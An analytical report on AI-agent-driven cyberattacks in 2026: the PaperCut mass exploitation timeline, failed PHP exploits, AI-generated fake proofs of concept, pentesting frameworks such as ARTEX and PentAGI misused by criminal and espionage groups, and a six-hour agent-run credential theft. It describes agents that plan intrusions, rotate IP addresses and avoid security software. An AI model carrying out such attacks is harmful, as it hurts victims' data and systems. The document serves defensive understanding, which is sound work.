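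An attacker's preference for n-days probably depends on the target. A criminal who will accept any victim can use an n-day against whoever has not updated. A spy who wants to get into one ministry needs a zero-day if the ministry has already installed the patch. But the criminals in the case that GTIG reported in May planned a mass attack and still chose a zero-day, so even attackers who want many victims do not always prefer n-days.

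### PaperCut, from zero-day to mass attack

Schools, universities and companies run PaperCut NG and PaperCut MF on their own servers to manage printing and charge for it. In August, attackers combined two zero-days in the software. One let them change the server's settings without signing in, and the other let them run code on the server.

Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) dates the earliest attack the security company saw to 26 August. The intruder spent less than two minutes on a customer's server and mainly looked up basic facts about the system. At 9:42 on the morning of 27 August, Australian time, a customer in education told PaperCut that someone appeared to have broken into its server. PaperCut first checked whether the attacker had used an old flaw that the customer had failed to patch, but found signs of an unknown flaw in the server's logs.

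PaperCut published an advisory the same day and told customers to take exposed servers off the internet. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* reports that PaperCut released the first emergency patches at 2:10 the next morning, about sixteen and a half hours after the customer's report. To release them sooner, PaperCut skipped its usual manual tests with real printers. More emergency patches followed because the company preferred to release partial protection early and strengthen it later.

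Defenders reproduced the attack almost as fast. Riley reports that security researchers and Huntress used LLMs to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Huntress confirms that it recreated the full attack on a standard installation but does not mention using an LLM, so the evidence that it used one is second-hand.

The large campaign began on 31 August. GreyNoise, which runs decoy systems to observe attackers, thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian. It had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since early July and reconstructed the following timeline.

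| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads PaperCut's advisory and both versions of the software |
| 15:54 | The attacker compares the versions, develops exploits and tests them on patched and unpatched servers |
| 16:09 | A scanning tool finds 462 servers that may be vulnerable |
| 16:35 | The attacker sets up a private copy of a victim's network for practice |
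| 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 21:00 | The attacker confirms full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign starts and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker used Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, to run hundreds of AI agents on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Almost half of the servers were in the education sector, probably because so many of PaperCut's customers are.

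The attacker first broke in three hours and 55 minutes after starting with an empty workspace, and two hours and 45 minutes after comparing the two versions. "Under four hours" and "under three hours" can therefore describe the same attack.

Independent evidence supports the order of events. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files recovered from the attacker's project, the earliest from 31 August. They include comparisons of patched and unpatched versions, followed within hours by a tool that could check many servers at once.

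The AI tools were slower and less reliable once inside a network. The attacker gained full control, as a domain administrator, at only 12 organisations, taking between five and 144 minutes. Vanderlee told Information Age that agents now achieve objectives "in seconds and minutes", which fits the campaign's launch and its best results, but not the typical outcome for a victim.

The attacker also had help from four days of public discussion. By 31 August, PaperCut had issued two rounds of patches and Huntress had described how the flaws worked. The attacker searched the internet for existing exploits before writing new ones, although GreyNoise doesn't report whether the search found any. An attacker who started an hour after the first patch would have had less to read and might have needed more than four hours.

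According to the FBI, PaperCut patched an earlier flaw in March 2023, and attackers began exploiting it in mid-April, two to six weeks later. In 2026 the mass campaign began less than five days after the patch. The comparison is rough because PaperCut announced in 2026 that attacks were already under way, while no attacks on the 2023 flaw were known when its patch came out. That announcement, as well as AI, may have shortened the gap.

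### PHP, where most of the exploits failed

A 2024 audit had raised one of the two PHP vulnerabilities patched on 21 October, but PHP's developers knew of no way to run code with it and could not agree on a fix. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the work stalled repeatedly over months.

A researcher at the security company Calif reported the bugs to the PHP Foundation on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found them too. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Calif's team used AI to help develop working exploits, which showed that the flaws were serious after all. Roughly 70% of websites run PHP.

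The foundation gave the patch to large hosting companies in advance so that they could protect their servers before anyone else could study it. But two days before the release, rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit. Early on 21 October, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix before the planned date. The foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

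A famous target, a patch, a video and a large audience made good conditions for patch diffing. Yet the PHP Foundation found no working exploit among those that circulated on the evening before the release, and most of the hundreds that followed over the next few days did not work either. On 30 October, Whittaker wrote that the first wave of mass attacks he had expected had not come. He thinks the flaws were too hard for most attackers to exploit.

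EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on real systems. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, also writes of "attempts" that several companies saw before the release. Whittaker, however, treats Amazon's finding as actual exploitation and suggests that the attackers had either stolen details of the bugs or found them independently.

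Attackers eventually succeeded. OffSeq, a site that collects vulnerability reports, lists confirmed break-ins that used the PHP flaws, including some on network devices made by Palo Alto Networks.

The time to exploit in this case depends on what counts as an exploit. It is minus four days if Amazon's attempt counts. If only a working attack counts, the figure depends on the date of the first confirmed break-in, which could be earlier or later than the patch.

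The difference from PaperCut probably comes more from the flaws than from the tools. A PaperCut attacker had to combine the program's features in an order its developers had not foreseen, but could read about much of this in published analyses. The PHP flaws were in code that nearly every web request passes through, but using them to take control of a server was difficult. In either case, an LLM can read the patch within minutes and may still fail to produce an exploit.

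### What a count of exploits includes

A count of "hundreds of exploits" may overstate the number of ways to attack, because it can include broken code, copies and files with no exploit in them. Most public exploits are proofs of concept, programs meant to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited. Anyone can upload one to GitHub, a website for sharing code, and an LLM can produce a plausible imitation in seconds.

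VulnCheck, a company that reviews public exploits by hand, saw this in December 2025 after the disclosure of React2Shell, a vulnerability in widely used web software. The first exploits were almost all useless AI output. The next afternoon one programmer posted one that worked, and others began to build on it. By noon on 10 December, a week after the disclosure, VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits from GitHub and rejected 127.

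A raw count would be 255. Even the 128 that passed probably relied heavily on one person's work, so they don't represent 128 separate successes. The first working exploit, on 4 December, mattered most to website owners, and the total hardly affected the danger after that.

The volume of public exploits and analyses keeps growing. VulnCheck's researchers reviewed more than 20,000 in 2025, and Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that they had already reviewed over 17,800 by mid-August 2026. AI is producing more of them, and fakes are now common after well-known disclosures. Still, the most common reason for rejecting a GitHub entry is that it contains no exploit code.

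Two WordPress vulnerabilities were disclosed on 17 July 2026. VulnCheck (2026) had its own exploit the next day and confirmed within about a week that more than 40 public exploits worked. Testing was easy because the vulnerabilities didn't depend on a plugin or an unusual setting.

By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only 1% of all the vulnerabilities disclosed that year, although VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of them. A rise in exploits is therefore weak evidence of a rise in attacks. It does make defenders' work harder, because they have to find the few exploits that work among thousands that don't.

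### Why zero-day counts measure something else

Along with the PHP exploits, Otto cites the rise in exploited zero-days, from 11 per month earlier in 2026 to 22 in August, as evidence of speed. But that count doesn't measure how fast attackers turn patches into exploits, because it excludes attacks that start with a patch, like those exploit_agent was built to make.

The count also doesn't measure the number of victims. The two PaperCut flaws would add two to the August figure whether attackers used them on three servers or 440. Most of the PaperCut break-ins would not add to the count because they happened in September, after the flaws had become n-days.

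The August jump may also be larger or smaller than it looks. Google warns that its numbers can change as investigators discover older incidents, so a monthly total depends partly on when someone noticed an attack. One unusually busy month also doesn't establish a trend, since annual totals have risen and fallen before. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives 100 zero-days for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025.

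The press accounts differ slightly on what period the figure of 11 a month covers. Otto presents it as the level before August, but Mascellino seems to treat it as the average for the year so far. If it includes August's 22, the previous seven months averaged only about 9.4, little more than in 2025. August would then stand out even more, but the evidence for a steady rise would be weaker.

### The trend in time to exploit

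Mandiant's published average for the time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 days in 2020 and early 2021, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the agent in Fang's study came later, so LLM agents can explain little of this fall. Attackers were already getting faster through better tools and more public information about flaws.

The average also covers only vulnerabilities that someone exploited. If attackers use one flaw in a hundred, the five-day average doesn't apply to the other 99. A website owner who treats the figure as a deadline for every patch would overestimate the danger of most flaws, but nobody knows on the day a patch is released whether attackers will exploit the flaw it fixes.

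The evidence for 2026 comes mostly from individual cases. Researchers had a working WordPress exploit the day after disclosure, and the BeyondTrust flaw was under attack within four days. PaperCut's second wave also took four days. Journalists and security companies write about fast attacks more often than slow ones, so these cases probably make the typical interval look shorter than it is. They do show that when a popular program has a serious flaw, it is no longer safe to assume that an exploit will take at least a few days to appear.

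GreyNoise's timeline is the better guide to what could come next. Roughly 98 hours passed between PaperCut's first patch and the campaign's first break-in, but the attacker started work less than four hours before the break-in. Faster models could shorten those four hours, but software that starts work by itself could remove most of the other 94.

### What a shorter interval means for a website owner

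The time to exploit matters to an owner only in relation to how long the owner takes to install a patch. In a simple model:

**exposure = installation delay − time to exploit**, or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose a school installs a patch 14 days after its release. If the first exploit takes 30 days to appear, the school is safe with 16 days to spare. If the exploit takes three hours, the school is exposed for 13 days and 21 hours. The table also includes two owners who patch faster, an exploit that appears after four days (as in the PaperCut campaign), and a zero-day that attackers started using a day before the patch.

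| Patch installed after | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 4 days | Exploit after 3 hours | Exploit 1 day before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | 10 days | 13 days 21 hours | 15 days |
| 2 days | None | None | 1 day 21 hours | 3 days |
| 2 hours | None | None | None | 1 day 2 hours |

For the school that waits two weeks, most of the added exposure came from the earlier fall in the time to exploit. The fall from 30 days to four added ten days of exposure, and a further fall to three hours adds less than four. An owner who patches within two days was safe from exploits that took four days, but is exposed for nearly two days if they take three hours. People who were already following expert advice therefore lose the most protection to automated attacks on new patches.

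Even an owner who installs the patch immediately has some exposure to a zero-day. PaperCut's customers could reduce that exposure only by taking their servers offline or blocking access to them.

An exposed server also won't necessarily be broken into, because an attacker still has to find it and get through whatever else protects it. GreyNoise recorded at least one case in which a Cloudflare firewall stopped an attack on a PaperCut server.

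The model does not hold for owners who have no patch to install. In late August, 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracked ran old versions that had no patch at the time. Greig cites a Talos estimate that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, although OffSeq later listed emergency patches for some older versions. Without a patch, a slower exploit only delays the start of the exposure, which lasts until the owner replaces the software or disconnects it.

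## Open-source penetration-testing agents used by attackers

Attackers can download and modify free, open-source multi-agent frameworks made for penetration testing instead of building their own. The Jerusalem Post's *Google warns of four AI cyberattack tools after FBI alert on ARTEX* lists four that Google found attackers using: CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI and PentAGI. A fifth, ARTEX, had caused enough trouble by October that Google named its guide for defenders after it.

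### How a framework divides the work

A user starts ARTEX by giving it a target and an objective, according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026). For example, a tester hired to find out whether a stranger could reach a dental clinic's patient records would give it the clinic's website as the target and reaching the records as the objective. A planner agent then breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools.

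Early tasks might be to list the clinic's machines that are reachable from the internet and identify the software on each. The workers run programs that human testers already use, such as nmap, which finds machines and the services they offer, and nuclei, which checks for known vulnerabilities. The LLM chooses the program, reads its output and judges whether the result matters.

Workers record their findings in a shared graph, a database of items and the connections between them. The clinic's graph might connect the booking page to its server, and that server to an outdated program. The planner reads the graph, drops tasks that no longer make sense and adds others. If the booking page is well protected but a worker has found a forgotten test copy of the site, the planner can redirect the work there. A conventional vulnerability scanner would finish its list of checks, and a person would have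 to notice that the test copy was the better target.

The graph also lets each agent look up only the output it needs, since a long test produces far more text than an LLM can read at once. Planning still uses a lot of text. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that planning one intrusion took roughly 1.4 billion input tokens, the word fragments that models read. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per million tokens, that would cost $140.

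A criminal could enter the same target and objective as a hired tester, and the framework could not reliably distinguish between them.

### The five frameworks

A developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer said it was for authorised testing, limited to the systems an owner has agreed to let a tester attack. Within ten weeks, ARTEX had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

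ARTEX accepts goals in ordinary language and has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one. It also has no built-in software for controlling hacked machines remotely, but an operator can add it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools. Cisco Talos repeatedly found ARTEX running alongside such remote-control software.

HexStrike AI, published by the GitHub account 0x4m4, uses MCP in the other direction, making security tools available to an AI program the operator may already have, such as Claude Code. The Jerusalem Post groups it with CyberStrikeAI and compares both to a control panel from which an attacker runs several attack programs at once.

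PentAGI has a web interface that shows the operator the agents at work and a graph of the attack. The newspaper reports that it is easier to use than the others and attracts entry-level operators. CAIRN specialises in organising agents to carry out a whole operation, from starting point to objective, without help.

The press accounts of Google's findings don't identify the makers of CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI or PentAGI, or quote them on what the tools are for.

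| Framework | Distinctive design | Reported use by attackers | Evidence of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | A planner directs parallel workers through a shared graph | Data theft in South Korea, the ConnectWise compromise, espionage against more than 200 organisations | Yes, in all three |
| CAIRN | Agents pursue one objective from start to finish | An intrusion in the US aerospace sector | Yes, though without details |
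| CyberStrikeAI | One control panel for many attack programs | On Google's list of attackers' tools | No case described |
| HexStrike AI | Adds security tools to an existing AI program | Reconnaissance against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform | None reported |
| PentAGI | Web interface that shows the agents' progress | Scans of organisations in Asia | None reported |

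Nobody knows how many attackers use these tools. The FBI reports that by early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles (the pages from which operators control the framework) open to the internet. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI. Some of these probably belong to professional testers, students or curious programmers, and one attacker may run several. But such searches miss every installation behind a firewall.

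### What attackers achieved with ARTEX

Google wrote its October guide in response to "recent intrusions" in which attackers used such frameworks. The FBI and the security company CrowdStrike have described three ARTEX campaigns from around that time, and the evidence that they succeeded varies considerably.

The clearest case of harm is in South Korea, where attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI writes in general terms that attackers use ARTEX to automate phases "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", but it doesn't separate the agents' work from the attackers' own in its summary of the South Korean case.

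The scale of the ConnectWise case is harder to measure. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other companies' computers, so a break-in there can expose many organisations at once. In October, attackers compromised customers of its cloud backup service. The FBI writes that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, or separate customer accounts. The Jerusalem Post, describing the FBI's findings, reports that the attackers tried to sign in to that many. Sign-in attempts can fail, so 2,250 is safer to read as the number of accounts within the attackers' reach than as the number they entered.

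CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the largest of the three campaigns. In the 11 days from 17 October, a group linked to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American firms in the defence, nuclear and semiconductor industries.

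Reported counts of compromised organisations range from nine to about 140. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, writes that the group compromised about 140 targets. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives nine organisations with confirmed activity after a break-in. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that the attackers guessed passwords and scanned for login details at twelve or more others.

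Both totals come from CrowdStrike. The company told Kapko that it had confirmed a compromise, or had "moderate confidence" of one, at about 70% of the 200 targets, which is about 140. At nine organisations it had confirmed what the intruders did once inside. The campaign had at least nine victims and may have had around 140, but Kapko's headline presents the probable cases as certain.

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Kapko that human intruders at a keyboard typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. More commands don't necessarily mean more progress, because an agent may run dozens of pointless checks where an experienced intruder would go straight to the right machine. It matters more that software can attack many victims in parallel, which a person at a keyboard can't do. Meyers said a campaign against 200 targets costs the attackers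 "very little".

According to Trent, a person still ran the campaign and was in charge of a hierarchy of agents, which shared what they learned, changed route when blocked and avoided machines with security software that might report them. The group has been active since 2021, and KIberblick reports that it probably adopted ARTEX to gain more footholds in less time, not to pursue a new mission.

The campaign also suggests that one of Google's conclusions may not apply to every espionage group. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google considers the four frameworks in its November findings too conspicuous, and too prone to hallucination, for spies who need to stay hidden. Less than three weeks earlier, CrowdStrike had described an espionage group using a similar tool. Google may be right about a patient operation against a single ministry, but a group that attacks 200 organisations at once can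 still succeed if many of them notice, as long as it keeps access to some of the others.

### An aerospace intrusion and scans across Asia

There is less evidence on the other frameworks. Riley reports that an attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion against the US aerospace sector, while Otto writes only of "activity targeting" an aerospace organisation. If "intrusion" is accurate, the attacker got in, but the press accounts don't cover how they did it, what they were looking for, or whether any data left the network.

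They also don't say which steps CAIRN automated. Its design would allow it to run a whole operation, but Riley cites the case as an example of the "discrete steps" that attackers automated. The attacker may have broken in by hand and then used CAIRN to explore the network, or may have used it only to find a way in.

In Asia, another attacker ran a customised platform built on PentAGI from late August to early October 2026. The platform itself scanned a wide range of organisations for vulnerabilities. Such a scan sends requests to a system and uses the replies to infer what software it runs and whether that software has a known flaw. Riley, Otto and The Jerusalem Post do not report that this attacker broke into anything.

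That may be because the attacker was compiling a list of weak systems to use later or sell, because the scans found little of value, or because Google could see the scanning but not what followed.

PentAGI may appeal to beginners, but someone who rebuilds it into their own platform is probably a competent programmer.

The best-documented use of HexStrike AI also stops short of a break-in. The attacker who combined it with Strix against a Japanese technology firm also targeted a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google concluded in its May report on the case that the combination could expand the search for weaknesses "with minimal human oversight", which leaves open whether a person or the software would have acted on the results.

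### Separate steps and the exploit_agent pipeline

exploit_agent and these frameworks have similar parts but start in different ways. Somebody has to give ARTEX a target and an objective before it does anything, whereas, according to GTIG, a new patch was enough to set off exploit_agent. Its operator could have been asleep when the patch came out.

In the aerospace and Asian cases, software did part of the job, and a person probably decided what to do with the result. An attacker who scans a thousand organisations with PentAGI still has to choose from a long list the next morning and find an exploit that works. Each such decision can delay an attack by hours or days. exploit_agent's design removed those delays between the patch and the attack.

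ARTEX needs more help to start than exploit_agent, but its record is stronger in other respects. ARTEX agents have worked inside victims' networks, and the FBI reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (the powers of an administrator) in under three hours. Victims' data was on the same server as exploit_agent, but the press accounts don't establish that exploit_agent's attacks obtained it.

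Cisco Talos writes that it has seen "full automation of the attack chain" by such frameworks, whereas Google describes the automation of "discrete steps." Its example is Hephaestus, a program that an operator installs with a single script and controls through Telegram. Hephaestus also uses commercial services, including some that get past CAPTCHAs.

But "full" may not mean every stage of an attack. In the same article, Talos predicts that the frameworks will "most likely" gain the ability to autonomously move through a network and find and steal data. If they can't do this yet, the chain that Talos saw probably ended before those stages. The FBI's description of ARTEX already includes data theft, so the two organisations either use different definitions or have seen different attacks.

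### The dispute over publishing the code

One argument for publishing these tools is that penetration testing is expensive. A thorough test takes skilled people days or weeks, so a school or small clinic may never commission one, and a larger company may test once a year while its software changes every week. A free framework could repeat the test after each update. The organisation would still have to pay for a model, but the studies of automated exploits by Fang and Ullah found costs of a few dollars per success, which suggests that the model need not cost much.

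There is also evidence that agents can do the work well. Red Hot Cyber's *ARTEMIS Leads in AI-Powered Pentesting, Outperforming Human Experts* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers from Stanford and elsewhere had ten professionals and several AI agents test a large university's live network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, a different program from ARTEX, divided the work among a team of agents and did better than most of the professionals. The trial shows that a framework can find real weaknesses on a live network when the owner cooperates, but not that organisations without security staff would run one or repair what it found.

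Critics argue that the same tools give attackers skills that used to take years to learn. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. Cisco Talos also writes that the frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs.

There is stronger public evidence that open frameworks help competent attackers hit more targets than that they make novices competent. The spies CrowdStrike reported on had years of experience before ARTEX existed, and the attacker in Asia could modify PentAGI. The FBI may well have seen beginners succeed with ARTEX, but its summaries of the South Korean and ConnectWise campaigns don't describe how skilled those attackers were.

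Attacks with AI agents are increasing. Kapko reports that CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (Marchive, 2026) describes a wave that appeared in Asia in September and was still spreading at the start of December. CrowdStrike's figures cover only two months, though, and some of the rise may come from the company having only recently learned to recognise these attacks. The figures also cover AI agents in general, so they can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without free frameworks.

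No one has made a comparable count of the benefits. A break-in at a bank leads to an investigation and perhaps news coverage, but when a hospital uses PentAGI to find a flaw and then fixes it, nobody outside hears about it. The documented harm from ARTEX far outweighs its documented benefit, partly because break-ins are more likely to be recorded than fixes.

Attackers also have an advantage in the first months after a release. They can use a new framework the day it appears, whereas an organisation has to learn about it, get permission to run it and then fix what it finds. Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July, and attackers were using it by August. The balance could shift towards defenders if they eventually run such tests routinely, but that will take longer than a few months.

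Autumn-27, the developer, made the ARTEX repository unavailable on 8 October after reports of abuse, apparently having come to see the harm as serious. By then other people had made forks, which are copies they could maintain and change themselves. The FBI also mentions archived copies, versions adapted for particular countries and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. The espionage campaign that CrowdStrike reported began nine days after the withdrawal.

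Some people who still distribute ARTEX have defended their decision. Cox (2026) reports in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* that he spoke to several people who offer it for public download. The title of his newsletter from the same day, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), is a quotation.

The argument that the code is already everywhere is a stronger defence for any one distributor than for all of them together. A determined attacker would find another copy if one were removed, but if most were removed, a casual criminal would have to search harder and might end up with a version that was old, broken or tampered with by a rival. The argument is also irrelevant to whether to publish the next framework, which nobody has copied yet.

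Short of keeping a framework secret, developers could supply it only to testing companies whose identity they have checked, or publish the planner without the parts that exploit vulnerabilities. Either restriction would make the tool less useful to the small organisations that stand to gain most from free testing. It also wouldn't stop every attacker, since Google reported in November that a group with links to China was building its own framework.

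## The credential theft campaign completed in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used AI agents there to steal thousands of credentials (passwords, keys and other secrets that give access to accounts). Planning the theft, building the software for it and carrying it out took less than six hours.

Google described the campaign in its AI Threat Tracker of 8 September. News sites were still covering it in mid-October, which can make it look more recent. The first sentence of Google's November edition links to the September one as background on attackers' move to multi-agent frameworks, but press accounts of the November findings give no new details about the campaign.

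Mandiant investigated the break-in and found that the attacker stole the credentials. That is better evidence of success than Google has published for exploit_agent, but Google has published little about the software.

### How the campaign ran

The attacker assembled the framework after getting into the cloud infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The framework consisted of an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. Programmers use such chatbots to write and run code by describing what they want. None of the accounts mentions ARTEX or another penetration-testing framework, so an ordinary programming tool and some text files may have been enough.

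CyberInsider describes the instruction files as operational playbooks. A playbook can set out the goal and the order of work while leaving the agent to decide how to handle anything unexpected.

The agents then scanned for vulnerabilities and collected credentials. Google calls the credentials "third-party", which probably means they belonged to people or organisations other than the owner of the cloud infrastructure. Google hasn't published how many organisations lost credentials, or whether most of the credentials were passwords, keys for programs or something else.

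Lojo (2026) writes in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* that the system fixed bugs that appeared while it was running, but neither she nor the other reporters give an example. A scanning program might, for instance, crash when a website replies in an unexpected format. An agent could read the error message, correct the program and restart it within minutes, whereas a program left running overnight without an agent would stay stopped until someone checked it in the morning.

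The agents also kept changing the IP addresses they sent requests from. Websites often block an address that sends too many. SiliconANGLE, CyberInsider and EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) all report that the traffic came from the hijacked organisation's own infrastructure, so it would have looked to the targets as if it came from a legitimate business. dev.ua's *Hackers are creating AI frameworks for mass credential theft* instead reports that the agents sent it through other compromised clouds. That is less likely to be right, because dev.ua was summarising another outlet's article and cloud customers can usually get many addresses from a single cloud.

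Two details in the coverage probably belong to a different case. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* names the playbooks as AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md. CyberInsider's fuller account places files with those names on an exposed server that GTIG found separately, which ran a platform called Recon. Recon managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, a figure that can be mistaken for the exact number behind the "thousands" in the six-hour campaign.

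### What the attacker did and what the agents did

| Step | Who or what did it | Within the six hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the cloud infrastructure | Probably a person | Probably not |
| Preparing the playbooks | A person, perhaps with AI help | Probably not |
| Writing the prompt | A person | Unclear |
| Planning the campaign and building its software | The chatbot, following the prompt and instructions | Yes |
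| Scanning for vulnerabilities and collecting credentials | Agents | Yes |
| Fixing errors and changing IP addresses | Agents | Yes |
| Selling or using the credentials | Unknown | Unknown |

The first row is disputed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by saying that attackers used AI agents to compromise the cloud resource, and it counts that break-in as part of the six hours. It later says that the attacker compromised the infrastructure to deploy the framework there. SiliconANGLE gives the same order, so this framework can't have carried out the original break-in. The attacker may have used another AI tool for the break-in, but nobody has reported one.

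It is also unclear how closely a person supervised the rest. SiliconANGLE says that troubleshooting and the changes of address "ran without an operator", but that covers only two tasks. Mitchell (2026) writes of "little manual input" in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, and Ofonagoro describes the agents in Google's September findings as working "under human direction". The attacker could have started the agents and left them unattended, or watched them throughout and corrected them occasionally.

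Somebody had to decide to start this campaign, which fits Google's statement in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use.

### What "under six hours" measures

Ofonagoro quotes Google as describing "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours". Lojo and ITPro both say that time covered planning, building and executing the campaign. It therefore seems to run from when the attacker gave the chatbot the job to when the agents had collected the credentials.

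Some accounts start or end the six hours at a different point. CyberInsider writes that the attacker needed less than six hours to "build and launch" the operation, in which case the theft itself could have lasted longer. ITPro's opening sentence counts from an earlier point, the break-in. Google's quoted phrase supports neither version, since it applies the six hours to the whole campaign and doesn't mention the break-in.

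The six-hour figure probably leaves out much of the preparation. The playbooks were written and tested beforehand, which may have taken an afternoon or several weeks. The attacker may also have been inside the cloud infrastructure for some time before starting. But playbooks can be reused, so the next campaign might need only the six hours and infrastructure to run on.

Six hours is also the elapsed time, so it doesn't show how long the attacker personally worked on the campaign, which could have been ten minutes.

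The number of stolen credentials doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. If the agents took 6,000 credentials, for example, all of them could have come from a single badly protected database, or each could have come from a different server. In a statement to The Hacker News (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026), GTIG's John Hultquist called the case "a mass exploitation campaign", which suggests many targets, but he didn't give a number.

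### How long the work would take people

*Autonomous AI Agent Credential Harvesting Campaign* (2026), which the security company Security Arsenal published on the day of Google's report, gives the only direct comparison. It estimates that a human crew would previously have needed "days" to write scripts, manage the list of targets, switch addresses and move between systems by hand. If "days" means two to five eight-hour working days, the crew would need 16 to 40 hours, roughly three to seven times as long as the agents.

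That range depends on an estimate the company doesn't explain. It doesn't say how it arrived at "days", how many people are in the crew or whether they start from nothing. Criminals who had run a similar campaign the month before would already have working scripts, and might finish in an afternoon too. A fair comparison would either give the crew the same head start as the agents, which had prepared playbooks, or include the time spent on the playbooks in the agents' total.

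Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* measured a different interval, the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its mass exploitation, which had fallen from weeks to days. In several incidents, attackers were installing cryptocurrency miners about 48 hours after disclosure. Those 48 hours include any wait before the attackers started work, so comparing them with the campaign's six hours would exaggerate the effect of AI.

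The agents probably saved little time on scanning, since ordinary scripts can already do it unattended. Most of the gain must have come from writing the software and repairing it when it broke, which used to require a programmer on hand. CyberInsider reports that GTIG's researchers saw nothing new in the hacking techniques and thought the case mattered because of how quickly and independently the agents combined existing ones.

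An experiment by the security company Palo Alto Networks supports this. Its researchers built a multi-agent framework and let it attack a Google Cloud environment that they had isolated and deliberately misconfigured. They concluded that AI doesn't necessarily create new ways in, but makes attacks on well-known configuration mistakes much faster. Because the researchers planted the mistakes, the test can't show how often agents would find such openings in a well-run company.

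The speed matters to the organisations under attack mainly because a six-hour campaign can finish overnight. Lojo points out that many security teams put alerts in a queue until a person can look at them. If the agents had started at 11 p.m., they would have finished before 5 a.m., and the first analyst to arrive in the morning would have been too late to stop the theft. Hultquist expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

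### "Offensive agentic harvesting"

Mitchell quotes GTIG as describing "a transition from passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". An **infostealer** is malware that collects passwords and similar secrets from the device it infects, and an endpoint is a device such as a laptop or phone.

It is unclear which operation GTIG means by "This operation". The description fits the six-hour campaign well, but it may refer to the Recon platform, which also handled stolen credentials in bulk. Mitchell quotes it at the end of the article, after passages on stolen AI accounts and a different cloud intrusion.

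An infostealer usually can't steal anything until the victim does something, such as installing a program. Microsoft describes campaigns against Mac users that relied on fake prompts and malicious installers. Suppose an accountant installs what appears to be a free PDF editor. The infostealer inside it copies whatever passwords are saved in the laptop's browser, along with the cookies that keep the accountant signed in to websites, and sends them to whoever runs the campaign.

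In the six-hour campaign, the agents searched for weak systems themselves and adjusted their methods when something went wrong. They didn't need anyone to open a file. If a supplier's vulnerable server stored the accountant's password, the agents could have stolen it from there, and neither the accountant's caution nor the laptop's antivirus program would have prevented it.

"Passive" somewhat understates the effort that infostealer operators put into getting their programs onto devices. Many run this work like a business. Boyton and Sancho's *From Stealers to Systems* describes operations in which people specialise in different jobs and affiliates take part, as in the ransomware trade. An attacker with AI agents may need fewer of these partners, because the agents can do some of the specialists' work.

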